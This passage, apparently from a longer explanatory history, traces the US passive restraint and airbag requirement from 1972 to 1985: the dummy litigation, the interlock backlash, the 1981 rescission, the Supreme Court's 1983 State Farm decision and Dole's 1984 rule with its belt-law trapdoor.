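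NHTSA defended its dummy only as the best available and promised better specifications later. It also promised that, in the meantime, it would not count a failed government test as a violation if the car had passed the manufacturer's test and the dummies accounted for the difference. The court called this second promise "illusory", because the agency itself would decide whether the dummies had caused the difference. The court struck out the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had written a better one. It also told the agency to reconsider how the rule treated convertibles, since a car with a soft top was very unlikely to pass a rollover test.

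Judge William Miller dissented only on the dummy. He argued that "objective" just meant measurable, and that limits on g-forces were plainly measurable. He thought the Act separated standards from the methods of testing compliance, so carmakers could help develop the dummy while they developed the airbag. On his reading, the agency only had to settle on a final dummy within a reasonable time before the deadline. He thought the majority's approach would postpone a promising safety device "indefinitely".

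The majority had the stronger practical argument, since it is unfair to threaten a company with fines when it cannot find out in advance whether its cars pass. The defect also turned out to be easy to fix, and the repair took eight months. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become the main focus of its work after the ruling. In April 1973 the agency proposed a replacement called the Hybrid II, which General Motors had developed with Alderson Research Laboratories, and it finalized the choice in August.

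But Miller was right to worry about the requirement itself, because the agency did not set a new deadline when it had its new dummy. By then the leadership had changed. After the 1972 election Nixon made Volpe ambassador to Italy, and Toms left the following March. Claude Brinegar, an oil executive, took over the department, and James Gregory, a chemist from the same company, took over NHTSA in August 1973. Gregory came to favour passive restraints, but he waited until March 1974 to propose requiring them, and then only from the 1977 models.

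The ruling also makes it harder to say how long Nixon's intervention delayed the requirement. The intervention formally moved the August 1973 deadline back two years, but that deadline depended on the same faulty dummy, so the court would presumably have blocked it anyway. The loss of pressure on the industry may have mattered more. Albaum finds little sign that manufacturers did much development work in the first years after the interlock gave them an alternative to airbags, although General Motors did keep testing and built some airbag cars.

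### The car that wouldn't start

The interlock arrived with the 1974 models, in the autumn of 1973. The engine would not start unless each person in front sat down first and then buckled up. Unbuckling later set off a light and a buzzer but did not stop the engine.

The interlock option was also weaker than the version NHTSA had announced, which would have held the belts to the same injury limits as airbags. Ford challenged the option in a second case, and in February 1973 the Sixth Circuit upheld it but ruled that the agency could not enforce those limits with a dummy the court had already rejected. NHTSA then removed the limits for the belts, so Standard 208 set no injury limits for ordinary 1974 cars, even for people wearing their belts.

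The interlock did get people to buckle up. General Motors watched 1,715 drivers of 1974 cars around Detroit and found 55 percent wearing the shoulder belt, while Ford counted 63 percent of 713 drivers wearing both belts. Ford's figure comes from owners whom it had invited in to discuss their new cars, during the first two months of the model year, so it's probably too high. IIHS did a more useful survey, because it compared two groups of city drivers:

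| | Cars with interlock | Cars with buzzer and light only |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers observed | 606 | 2,246 |
| Lap and shoulder belts | 44% | 8% |
| Lap belt only | 9% | 19% |
| Any belt | 53% | 27% |

With the interlock, use of both belts rose more than fivefold, and use of any belt about doubled. Nothing else tried in the United States had raised belt use nearly as much. In an earlier IIHS survey, lap belt use rose from 16 to 18 percent with a one-minute buzzer and warning light, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A campaign of prime-time television advertisements had no measurable effect.

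Drivers hated the interlock. By 19 October 1973, a few weeks into the model year, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it, over 98 percent of them hostile. Dealers complained that it put off buyers. Many owners disconnected it, often with a mechanic's help, and newspapers ran stories about cars that would not start for no reason.

Congress took up the matter in August 1974. Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, offered a House amendment to ban the interlock and guarantee that buyers of later models could choose belts instead of passive restraints. Members swapped stories about stranded motorists and talked about individual liberty. Moss, who led the opposition, barely defended the interlock and focused on trying to save the passive restraint rule. The amendment passed by 339 votes to 49. In September the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar proposal, then withdrew it for procedural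 reasons.

Insurers, consumer groups and Brinegar lobbied to keep passive restraints out of the ban, and the final law was a compromise. It ended the interlock requirement and any buzzer that kept sounding until people buckled up. To require any restraint other than a belt, the department would have to hold a public hearing and then send the rule to Congress, which had 60 days to reject it. President Ford signed the law on 28 October 1974. Later that year Congress cancelled the grants it had offered to states for passing belt use laws.

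Within a few months, Congress had removed the one device that got Americans to wear belts, cut the money for laws that might have done the same, and made it harder to require the technology that protected people who didn't wear them. Most of the members who voted for these measures must have thought they were getting rid of an annoyance rather than setting policy on crash injuries.

### Coleman's experiment

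Gregory used the fight over the interlock as a reason to put off a final decision on his March 1974 proposal. Over the next two years, officials mostly argued about costs and benefits. President Ford asked in a speech whether airbags had proved cost-effective enough to require in every car. A public hearing in May 1975 lasted five days, and the carmakers, now including General Motors, were united against the rule. Inside NHTSA, the official in charge of vehicle standards wanted to go ahead, while the head of research was more cautious.

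Before leaving office in the spring of 1976, Gregory recommended passive restraints for drivers by the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later. He called the lack of field data the "Achilles heel" of the case for airbags. Airbags had inflated in 89 crashes, in which four people died and 20 had moderate or severe injuries. One of the four was a baby lying unrestrained on the front seat, and two others died in crashes that destroyed the passenger compartment. Gregory thought the agency knew enough to proceed, but he expected the public and Congress to object.

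William Coleman, who had replaced Brinegar as Secretary of Transportation in 1975, took over the decision himself. On 9 June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) announced another public hearing for August and proposed to extend the existing standard by a year, to 31 August 1977.

Coleman announced his decision on 6 December 1976, a month after President Ford had lost the election. "I am convinced that the airbag technically does work," he told reporters, adding that carmakers could produce it at a reasonable cost. But he declined to require it because he was also convinced that most Americans would not accept it. He feared that a public backlash would lead Congress to veto the rule after carmakers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing for it. Instead, he asked the carmakers to sell 500,000 airbag cars over two years so that people could get used to them.

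Coleman's fear that drivers would resent airbags as they had the interlock was reasonable, but he had little evidence for it and made that evidence sound stronger than it was. General Motors had sold few airbag cars, but the airbag was an option that cost extra, so low sales were weak evidence that drivers would resent one in every car. When the carmakers' own trade association polled licensed drivers, it found less opposition to a law requiring airbags than to one requiring people to wear belts. An IIHS survey also found that about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them, though people who approve of airbags in a survey may still resent paying for them.

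Coleman's staff negotiated through Christmas and most of January, and he announced the agreements on 18 January 1977, two days before he left office:

| Company | What it agreed to |
|---|---|
| Ford | 140,000 cars with driver's airbags, in the 1980 and 1981 model years |
| General Motors | Capacity for 300,000 airbag cars over the same period, up to 50,000 of them with the driver's bag only |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,250 cars with driver's airbags, in the 1980 and 1981 model years |
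| Volkswagen | At least 125,000 cars with automatic belts, from 1975 to 1980 |

This came to about 440,000 airbag cars, close to Coleman's target and more than 35 times as many as had been built until then. But the carmakers would not sign without an exit clause, so Coleman accepted one that would end the agreements if the department formally proposed a new passive restraint rule. A new administration friendlier to regulation was about to take office, so the clause was likely to matter very soon.

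### Adams's rule

Brock Adams, President Carter's Secretary of Transportation, reopened the question within weeks. In April 1977 he held a hearing on passive restraints with more than 70 witnesses, the department's sixth on the subject since 1969 by IIHS's count. He kept asking the witnesses why carmakers had practically stopped developing passive restraints in the early 1970s, after the government eased its pressure. American Motors replied that this was a "very complex and intricate subject". Ford and General Motors asked for more field experience. Adams maintained that his new proposal had already released the companies from Coleman's agreements, so the demonstration ended before anyone had built a car for it.

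Coleman's programme would have put hundreds of thousands of airbags on the road by 1981, so abandoning it was a real loss. Adams replaced it with a rule that covered every car, but the rule would not begin until the 1982 model year, and a later secretary could withdraw it.

Adams issued that rule at the end of June 1977. It applied only to the front seats and, like the earlier versions, left the choice of device to the carmaker. He phased it in by the length of the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, because airbags were easier to fit in big cars:

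| Model year | Cars covered |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Wheelbase above 114 inches |
| 1983 | Wheelbase of 100 inches or more |
| 1984 | All cars |

Adams and Coleman largely agreed on the facts. Both thought that passive restraints worked, would save thousands of lives a year, and were affordable for motorists. They disagreed about what the interlock episode had shown. Adams argued that people had resented the interlock because it forced them to do something every time they drove, whereas a passive restraint by definition requires no action. His was the better reading of the evidence, at least for airbags. It fits automatic belts less well, because people can still find them a nuisance even though they don't have to fasten them.

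Congress could have vetoed the rule but did not. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm, then sued Adams, arguing that the rule went too far, and Nader sued him, arguing that it came too late. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule against both challenges in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979).

The foundation's best evidence was that airbag cars had been involved in more fatal frontal crashes than the department's laboratory tests had led it to expect. The court replied that only about 12,000 such cars existed and that several of the crashes were extraordinary, so the excess did not prove much. That reasoning was sound, but such a small sample could not prove that airbags worked either. The department relied on more than 2,000 crash tests to show that they did. The judges also accepted the department's assurance that bags which inflated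 more gently at first would push a child near the dashboard out of danger, which later proved too optimistic.

Nader objected to the four-year wait and to the phase-in. The Act normally allowed only a year, and he argued that saving carmakers money did not justify taking longer. The court disagreed, reasoning that a rule that forces new technology has to allow time for factories to prepare and for the public to understand its purpose.

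Adams had maintained that the law did not require him to consider whether the public would accept passive restraints. The court held that it did, because a safety device that people disconnect is neither practicable nor useful. Adams won on this point only because he had explained anyway why he expected little resistance. A later secretary who predicted that people would disconnect their restraints could cite this holding against the rule.

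In 1980 Congress tried again to change the schedule, with a compromise that would have given carmakers more time in exchange for committing to offer some airbags. It failed to pass, so Adams's rule was still in force at the end of the year, with its first deadline eight months away.

### What caused the delay?

The first deadline had moved from January 1972 to September 1981, a delay of 116 months. The table divides that delay according to who or what did most to move the date at each step.

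| Deadline moved from | To | Months | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1972 | August 1973 | 19 | Technical: carmakers needed time to develop and produce airbags |
| August 1973 | August 1975 | 24 | Political: Nixon's order to Volpe |
| August 1975 | September 1976 | 13 | Legal: the ruling on the dummy, and a slow response to it |
| September 1976 | September 1981 | 60 | Public and political: the interlock backlash, Coleman's decision, and Adams's long lead time |

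The figures are rough, and the last row mixes several things. Adams allowed just over four years between his order and the first deadline, and some of that was ordinary time for tooling up. If Gregory had issued a final rule at the end of 1974 with the same lead time, it would have taken effect in early 1979. By that estimate, indecision after the interlock ban delayed the requirement by about two and a half years.

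Litigation caused less of the delay than the amount of it would suggest. Courts upheld the agency's power to impose the passive restraint requirement in both 1972 and 1979. In 1972 the court also asked for a better crash-test dummy, which took eight months.

The political and public causes are hard to separate because one led to the other. Nixon's order led to negotiations, which produced a rule that let carmakers fit interlocks. The interlocks angered drivers, and their anger led to the congressional veto. Coleman feared the veto, so he chose not to require airbags, though he believed they would save thousands of lives a year. Hardly any of the people whose anger worried him had ever sat in a car with an airbag.

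## Why was the rule rescinded in 1981, and what did the Supreme Court decide in 1983?

At the start of 1981, eight months before the first deadline in Adams's rule, American carmakers were in serious trouble. Sales of domestic cars fell from 8.3 million in 1979 to 6.2 million in 1981, and about 200,000 car workers had lost their jobs. Ronald Reagan had just won the presidency on a programme that included cutting regulation. Albaum describes a December 1980 memo in which David Stockman, soon to be Reagan's budget director, named the airbag rule as one to rescind quickly.

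In February 1981 Drew Lewis, the new Secretary of Transportation, proposed giving large cars another year to comply, until September 1982. His department argued that the rule would raise the price of large cars and push buyers towards smaller ones, where foreign companies were strong. It also estimated that the delay would cause 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries. By April, when Lewis adopted the delay, the department had begun to doubt that people would use automatic belts and had lowered its estimate to between 75 and 490 deaths. It weighed those deaths against the $292 million in profits and 13,200 jobs it expected to be lost without the delay.

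The White House announced the decision on 6 April as part of a plan to help the car industry by eliminating 35 air quality and safety rules. The same day, the department proposed to review the whole passive restraint requirement, with rescission as one of three options. Lewis had already told a meeting of car dealers that he would have liked a four-year moratorium.

The delay also threatened the plans of the one company that was about to install airbags. Mercedes-Benz told NHTSA that it had been preparing to put them in all its 1982 models and was now reconsidering. Ford had cancelled its plan for airbags in large Lincolns that February, citing the shrinking market for large cars, rising costs and the long-standing concern that the bag could injure children close to it.

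### How a detachable belt came to count as passive

The D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982) traces how NHTSA came to let carmakers meet its passive restraint rule with a belt people could leave off, although it had not set out to do so. When the agency first allowed automatic belts in 1971, it said that the emergency release must not separate the belt. A lever could let the belt spool out, for example, so that a trapped person could climb free. In April 1974 one carmaker persuaded the agency to accept an ordinary buckle instead, as long as an interlock and a buzzer pushed people to refasten it. After Congress banned both that October, NHTSA deleted them from the rule but still allowed the buckle.

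In 1978 General Motors asked permission to use a continuous belt, which spools out but does not detach, because it expected getting people to use automatic belts to become a major concern. NHTSA agreed, and carmakers could then comply with an airbag, a continuous belt or a detachable belt. But by 1981 General Motors was planning to use detachable belts, which it called "less coercive".

In 1977 officials had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 they expected them in less than 1 percent, with automatic belts, mostly detachable, in the rest. The evidence that most belts would be detachable was thin. Of the sixteen carmakers that took part in the review, only General Motors and Chrysler said outright that they would use detachable belts. Three others expected to, five predicted that the industry would, and six gave no indication. Still, the forecast was probably right, since a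 detachable belt was cheap and a buyer who disliked it could leave it detached.

Airbags also cost more per car when fewer were made. NHTSA estimated that one would cost $200 to $330 per car if every car had it, but as much as $1,200 if a company made only 10,000 a year. So each company that chose belts made airbags more expensive for any company that still wanted them.

### What NHTSA argued

NHTSA published the rescission on 29 October 1981. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

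1. Nearly all new cars would have detachable automatic belts.
2. Once someone unhooks such a belt, it is no different from a manual belt, and only 11 percent of people were wearing those.
3. The agency therefore could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points.
4. The rule would cost about $1 billion a year, or $89 per car, and belt use would have to reach 24 percent to justify that.

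The agency also feared that people might see the belts as "an expensive example of ineffective regulation", cut them out of their cars, and resist later safety measures.

Almost everything depends on the third step. The agency's own analysis estimated that if belt use reached 60 percent, the rule would save 8,750 lives a year. If lives saved rise in proportion to belt use, each percentage point above 11 saves about 180 people, which gives the following:

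| Belt use under the rule | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 700 | $1.4 million |
| 24% (NHTSA's break-even) | about 2,300 | $430,000 |
| 60% | 8,750 | $114,000 |

(This leaves out serious injuries, which would make the rule look better in every row. NHTSA expected 176,900 fewer of them a year at 60 percent use.)

NHTSA was right to reconsider a billion-dollar rule after learning that it might save 700 people instead of 8,750. But the problem was the detachable belt, the weakest device the rule allowed, and carmakers had chosen it themselves. The belt's weakness became the reason to drop the rule, and General Motors and Chrysler had already described that weakness in their comments on the April delay. They wrote that they would comply by installing detachable belts, and that because the belts were detachable, people were unlikely to use them more than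 manual ones.

Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under President Carter, complained to a House committee that the government was letting the companies decide the issue by offering "the worst possible system". That was a fair description of the effect, whatever the motive. The companies argued that buyers would refuse to pay for airbags and would hate any belt they could not unhook. If so, no version of the rule would have worked, but NHTSA did not show that the companies were right.

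### Would 15 percent wear the belts, or 60?

The best evidence came from two small cars that their makers had already sold with automatic belts. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, set out NHTSA's figures:

| Car | Number sold | Interlock? | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | about 350,000 | Yes | 34% | 84% |
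| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | 8,000 | Yes | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 13,000 | No | 31% | 70% |

Automatic belts more than doubled belt use in every case. That result is hard to apply to a country where only 11 percent of people wore belts, because the people who bought cars with automatic belts were already three times as likely to buckle up.

NHTSA tried two methods of estimating how far automatic belts would raise national seat belt use from 11 percent. In one set of Volkswagen data, automatic belts raised use from 36 to 81 percent. Adding the same 45 percentage points would bring national use to 56 percent, while multiplying by the same factor, about 2.3, would bring it to 25 percent. Scaling the odds that someone wears a belt, which NHTSA did not try, gives about 48 percent. The agency settled on a range of 15 to 60 percent.

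Even with the multiplier, belt use comes out just above the 24 percent break-even. To justify rescinding the rule, NHTSA therefore had to argue that the real figure would be near the bottom of its range or below it. It gave four reasons. Rabbits and Chevettes were small, and people in small cars wore belts more often. Rabbit owners were richer and better educated than average. Many had chosen automatic belts, while under the rule everyone would get them. Finally, most of the cars had interlocks, which the agency thought explained four-fifths of the increase.

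The last claim matters most. If the interlock caused four-fifths of the 50-point rise in belt use in Rabbits, the belt itself added only 10 points, and national use would reach 21 percent, which isn't enough. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that NHTSA had not documented the four-fifths figure, and the 1980 Chevette is strong evidence against it. After General Motors removed the interlock from that car, automatic belts raised use by 39 points, compared with 38 before the removal.

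NHTSA had a partial answer. On the 1980 Chevette, only the lap portion of the belt detached and the shoulder portion was continuous, so the agency classed that system as coercive too. The difference is real, but it also means that nobody had good data on the fully detachable belts that carmakers planned to install. NHTSA's lawyers admitted this in court, and the sensible response would have been to test some of those belts.

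William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had served on Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, did an analysis funded by a group of insurers. He assumed that 60 percent of people would use automatic belts, which was at the other end of the range. He calculated that the April delay would cost society about five times what it saved. By August he estimated that a passive restraint rule would bring net benefits of $2.5 billion a year. Albaum reports that assumed belt use was the only significant difference between Nordhaus's analysis and NHTSA's.

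Nordhaus's 60 percent was probably too high for belts that people could unhook and leave off, but his conclusion about the rule held for any figure above 24 percent. NHTSA's case depended on a figure below 24 percent, and the agency had very little evidence for one.

Two other economists, whom nobody had paid to study the question, took a position between the two sides. In *Auto Safety Regulation*, Arnould and Grabowski (1981) asked why fewer than 20 percent of people wore seat belts when they were so effective. They thought people were bad at paying attention to rare events. The chance of a serious injury on any one trip is tiny, so even a small nuisance puts people off wearing a belt. An automatic belt removes that nuisance for people willing to wear one, while slightly inconveniencing those who aren't.

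Their cost-benefit analysis found large benefits from automatic belts and almost none from airbags, because airbags cost so much. Grabowski told NHTSA's August 1981 hearing that automatic belts would be worth having even if they raised belt use by only 15 to 20 percent. His evidence weakened the case for rescission, but also the position of advocates who wanted the rule mainly as a way to get airbags.

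### Peck's decision

Raymond Peck, whom Lewis had chosen to run NHTSA, was a Washington lawyer known for opposing the expansion of regulation. He presided over the August hearing and cross-examined many of the witnesses, then wrote the first draft of the decision while on holiday in Colorado, away from his staff. When he came back, he called the senior staff in on a Saturday and told them he had no alternative but to rescind the rule. Michael Finkelstein, the associate administrator for rulemaking, recalled telling him, with some profanity, that the decision was stupid.

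At his press conference on 23 October, Peck said of his staff that "in some form or another, they all argued to retain this standard". The following March, he told Congress that everyone had agreed that the standard was "dumb" and that the belts would not work, and that they had wanted to keep it only because carmakers would never introduce airbags without it. Three of the senior staff later told Albaum that they had made clear they disagreed with the rescission.

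These accounts can be reconciled. The staff could think the rule was badly written and still want to keep it, because it was the only pressure on carmakers to install airbags. Peck thought he could persuade carmakers to install them. He later lobbied Mercedes-Benz and Ford, with some results, but he had already given up his main source of leverage by rescinding the rule. Carmakers started dismantling their passive restraint programmes within hours of the announcement.

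Peck always insisted that the decision to rescind the rule was his alone, and there's no evidence of a White House order like the one Nixon gave Volpe. No order was necessary, since Peck had said at his confirmation hearing that he personally thought automatic restraints should be optional. He recalled that Stockman was astonished when he heard the decision by phone. Two of Peck's staff remembered the call, but they could not hear Stockman's side of it. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed the rule at the budget office, told Albaum that his review was very cursory because he knew the president was sceptical of the standard. DeMuth also thought he had discussed the issues with Peck beforehand.

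### The D.C. Circuit, 1982

The car insurer State Farm and a trade association of other insurers sued. On 1 June 1982, three judges of the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously that the rescission was unlawful.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the decision, not whether they would have made the same choice. A court can therefore reject a policy it might have accepted if the agency had explained it.

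Judge Abner Mikva, writing for the court, thought the case called for an especially hard look. Congress had considered passive restraints in 1974, 1977 and 1980 without abolishing them, and he took this as a sign of commitment to the idea. He found two main faults with the rescission.

The first was about evidence. NHTSA had relied on "substantial uncertainty" about belt use. Mikva thought that because the agency had once found that the rule would save lives efficiently, it needed some evidence to the contrary before abandoning it. He found "not one iota" of evidence that belt use would rise by less than 13 points. He accepted that uncertainty might justify suspending or amending the rule, but not scrapping it.

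The second was about alternatives. Mikva reasoned that if detachable belts worked as badly as NHTSA claimed, they were not passive restraints, and the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them. NHTSA had spent 15 pages of its analysis on whether to exempt the middle front seat, but it had declined to analyse airbags or continuous belts, calling such an analysis "a mythical paper exercise" because carmakers did not plan to use them. The third judge, Harry Edwards, relied mainly on the lack of evidence and did not adopt the reasoning about alternatives.

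NHTSA's own numbers are enough for a rough version of the comparison it refused to make. Its estimate of 8,750 lives implies that about 36,000 front-seat occupants would die each year if nobody wore a belt. Airbags in every car would protect the 89 percent who were unbelted. They would save about 12,700 lives a year if they cut the risk of death by 40 percent, as federal officials estimated, or about 7,900 at a more pessimistic 25 percent. At $200 to $330 for each of roughly 11 million new cars, airbags would cost $2.2 to $3.7 billion a year, or $180,000 to $470,000 per life saved. Most of that range is below the $430,000 implied by NHTSA's break-even point for belts.

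This calculation ignores injuries, and the effectiveness estimates were based on very little road experience. Arnould and Grabowski were also less impressed with airbags. But the calculation shows that requiring airbags alone was a serious option by the agency's own figures.

The D.C. Circuit gave NHTSA 30 days to propose a timetable for reconsidering. In August the court set a provisional deadline of September 1983 for passive restraints and asked whether carmakers could meet it. Relying on what manufacturers had told it, NHTSA replied in October that they could not comply before September 1985. In November the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and the D.C. Circuit withdrew its order.

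### The argument before the Supreme Court

The justices heard the case on 26 April 1983. The Supreme Court's official transcript, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), is a good guide to the government's best arguments. Solicitor General Rex Lee said that agencies often have to predict how people will behave, and that when nobody can know the answer, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. He argued that an agency that had to disprove its old predictions before changing course would be stuck with whatever it had tried first. Adams had not had to disprove Coleman's predictions in 1977, so in Lee's view Lewis should not have to disprove Adams's.

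This was a strong point, and the Court later accepted part of it. But Lee went much further, saying that the agency had no duty to set out facts supporting its decision, though doing so was good practice. One justice asked whether Lewis could lawfully have rescinded the rule in February, before making any findings. Lee answered, to laughter, that he "would certainly still have defended what he did".

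A justice also asked whether the agency should have considered continuous belts or airbags. Lee said no, because the 1966 Act had never required passive restraints. Lloyd Cutler, arguing for the carmakers, added that the April 1981 proposal had not listed an airbags-only rule among its options, and that NHTSA therefore could not have adopted one without another round of public comment.

### What the Court decided

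On 24 June 1983 all nine justices agreed that the rescission was arbitrary and capricious. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, first rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should apply the same test to rescinding a rule as to declining to issue one, which courts rarely second-guess. The Act's clause on judicial review covers orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard. An agency that withdraws a rule is also reversing its own earlier judgement, so it must give an explanation that may not be required of an agency that never acted.

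But he also rejected Mikva's extra-hard look. Congress's failure to veto the rule in 1977 was not a command to keep it, he wrote, and even clear approval then would not have stopped NHTSA from changing its mind later. The ordinary test was enough. He listed four ways an agency can normally fail it:

- It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem.
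- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence.
- Its explanation is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

NHTSA failed on the second. It had found fault with detachable belts while still saying that airbags worked, and "not one sentence" of its decision discussed requiring airbags alone. White thought that even if NHTSA was right about the belts, this justified at most amending the rule to stop accepting them.

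The Supreme Court refused to let carmakers' plans settle the matter. It wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade and lost, and that its choice of an ineffective belt was no reason to revoke the standard. The Court added that Congress had passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Act because carmakers were not responsive enough to safety concerns.

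The government's lawyers offered reasons, some of them good, why an airbag rule might have been a bad idea, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. White disregarded them because NHTSA had not given them in 1981, and a court judges an agency on the reasons it gave at the time. He also answered Cutler's point about public comment, saying that even if an airbags-only rule needed a new proposal, NHTSA could have suspended the old rule while it studied one.

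The Court held that NHTSA had to consider requiring airbags because they were already one of the permitted ways to meet the existing standard, and the agency had found in 1977 that they were effective and worth their cost. White did not say that an agency must consider every alternative anyone can think of.

### The split over detachable belts

The Court divided five to four on detachable belts. White agreed with Lee that an agency may revoke a rule because of serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence that the rule will fail, which was a retreat from Mikva's position. He also let NHTSA decide how much to infer from the Rabbit and Chevette data. But he held that the agency had to explain its uncertainty, and that it had missed something obvious. Unlike a manual belt, which has to be fastened on every trip, an automatic belt keeps working until someone unhooks it. Surveys suggested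 that 20 to 50 percent of motorists wore belts some of the time. Such people would need to reattach an automatic belt only once for it to go on working.

Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Lewis Powell and Sandra Day O'Connor, thought NHTSA's explanation for giving up on detachable automatic belts was adequate, though "by no means a model". The agency had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise a little and had judged that the gain was not worth the cost. Rehnquist thought it was reasonable to doubt evidence from people who had chosen to buy cars with automatic belts and interlocks. He otherwise agreed with the majority that NHTSA should have explained why it gave up on airbags and continuous belts.

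White had the better argument about how people behave, and evidence from the 1980 Chevette supports it. But Rehnquist was more persuasive about the role of judges, because White's point about inertia was a plausible guess about a belt that hardly anyone had used, and making such guesses is normally an agency's job.

Rehnquist ended by saying, in a passage lawyers still quote, that NHTSA's change of view seemed to be related to the election of a president from a different party. A new administration may weigh costs, public resistance and uncertainty differently from the last one, he wrote, and an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise its rules. He added that the administration must stay within the limits Congress has set and may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes.

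This is consistent with the unanimous part of the ruling. An election can explain why an agency reopens a question, and even why it gives more weight to cost, but the agency still had to provide the missing analysis of airbags.

### What the Court left open

The Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's judgment and sent the matter back for further consideration, as the D.C. Circuit later recounted in *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Dole*. It did not restore the rule's dates, set a deadline for a new decision, or order anyone to install an airbag. White added in a footnote that NHTSA had enough justification to keep the rule suspended in the meantime. Rehnquist noted that the agency could still rescind the entire standard if it found a rational explanation.

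The insurers had won, but carmakers still had no deadline for installing passive restraints. The ruling mainly made it harder for the department to do nothing. The department now had to examine airbags on their merits and publish its reasons, knowing that State Farm could sue again. It issued a new rule in 1984.

The case has since become a standard authority on how agencies may change policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one, as long as it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it. The Court applied the same approach in April 2025 in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes.

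That same month President Trump told agencies in a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, to identify rules that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them, without public comment where the law allows. Peck had argued that the passive restraint rule was bad policy, and he lost because he had not considered a better alternative. An agency that repeals a rule as unlawful instead makes a legal claim, which judges decide for themselves, and it has less need to show that it considered alternatives.

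## How did airbags finally get into American cars?

Elizabeth Dole became Secretary of Transportation early in 1983, a few months before the Supreme Court told her department to reconsider passive restraints. Her colleagues recalled that she had no settled view on them. Her general counsel, James Burnley, led an informal task force on the issue and thought the courts would not accept rewritten arguments for rescission. The carmakers asked for rescission anyway, and nearly all wanted states to require seat belt use instead.

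The task force liked the idea of belt use laws too. They would save lives at once and cost almost nothing, and leaving the matter to the states would please a White House that disliked the federal rule. But Burnley told Albaum in an interview that Dole also demanded a significant number of airbags on the road, and that she thought automatic belts were the worst option because people could disable them so easily.

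Dole took her plan to President Reagan after his senior staff endorsed it. She had a neurosurgeon waiting outside in a limousine in case Reagan wanted a medical briefing, but he agreed without one.

### The rule of July 1984

Dole announced her decision on 11 July 1984. The Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required automatic protection for the driver and front passenger in a rising share of each carmaker's new cars:

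| Cars built from | Share required | Share required if every one earned the extra credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1986 | 10% | 6.67% |
| 1 September 1987 | 25% | 16.67% |
| 1 September 1988 | 40% | 26.67% |
| 1 September 1989 | 100% | No credit |

A car earned credit as one and a half cars if it protected the driver automatically with something other than a belt, which in practice meant an airbag. The front passenger still needed automatic protection, but a belt could provide it.

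The credit was too small to make airbags the cheaper choice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) put the cost of automatic belts for both front seats at $40 a car, and of a driver's airbag at $220, if companies made them in large numbers. By those figures, a company could earn three credits by putting automatic belts in three cars for $120, or a driver's airbag and a passenger's automatic belt in each of two cars for about $480. But the credit also meant converting fewer cars, which helped if a company was short of engineers.

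The rule also contained a clause that could cancel it. If states with two thirds of the US population passed adequate belt use laws before 1 April 1989, the requirement would disappear everywhere, including in states with no such law. Opponents called this the trapdoor. Laws in the 16 most populous states would have been enough to open it. To count, a law had to:

- cover the driver and the front passenger by the door whenever the car was moving, with only medical exemptions
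- carry a penalty of at least $25 for each violation
- allow courts to reduce the damages paid to crash victims who had not worn a belt
- come with programmes to educate the public and to evaluate the law
- take effect by 1 September 1989

Dole's department argued that well-enforced belt laws would bring the greatest benefits most quickly. Speed was a real advantage, because a requirement for new cars takes about a decade to reach most of the cars on the road. But the department's own estimates gave little reason to cancel the requirement once two thirds of people were covered:

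| Measure, once fully in place | Extra lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| Airbags in all cars, nobody wearing belts | 3,780–8,630 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 20% use | 520–980 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 70% use | 5,030–7,510 |
| Laws covering two thirds of people, 40% use | 1,900–2,410 |
| Laws covering two thirds of people, 70% use | 3,970–5,030 |

If 70 percent of the people affected wore belts in either case, automatic belts would save about 40 percent more lives than the laws. If hardly anyone used automatic belts, as Peck had predicted in 1981, the laws would look much better. The country could have had both, but Dole's rule made people choose between them.

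### How the belt laws missed the target

When Dole issued the rule, New York was the only state with a belt use law for adults. The carmakers founded and paid for a group called Traffic Safety Now to lobby for more. Nader wrote in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags* that General Motors chairman Roger Smith was privately boasting that he would get laws in states with over two thirds of the population within a year. Nader was hostile to GM, but that was certainly the share of the population the companies needed. Legislators introduced belt bills in 47 of the 49 states whose legislatures met in 1985, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency.

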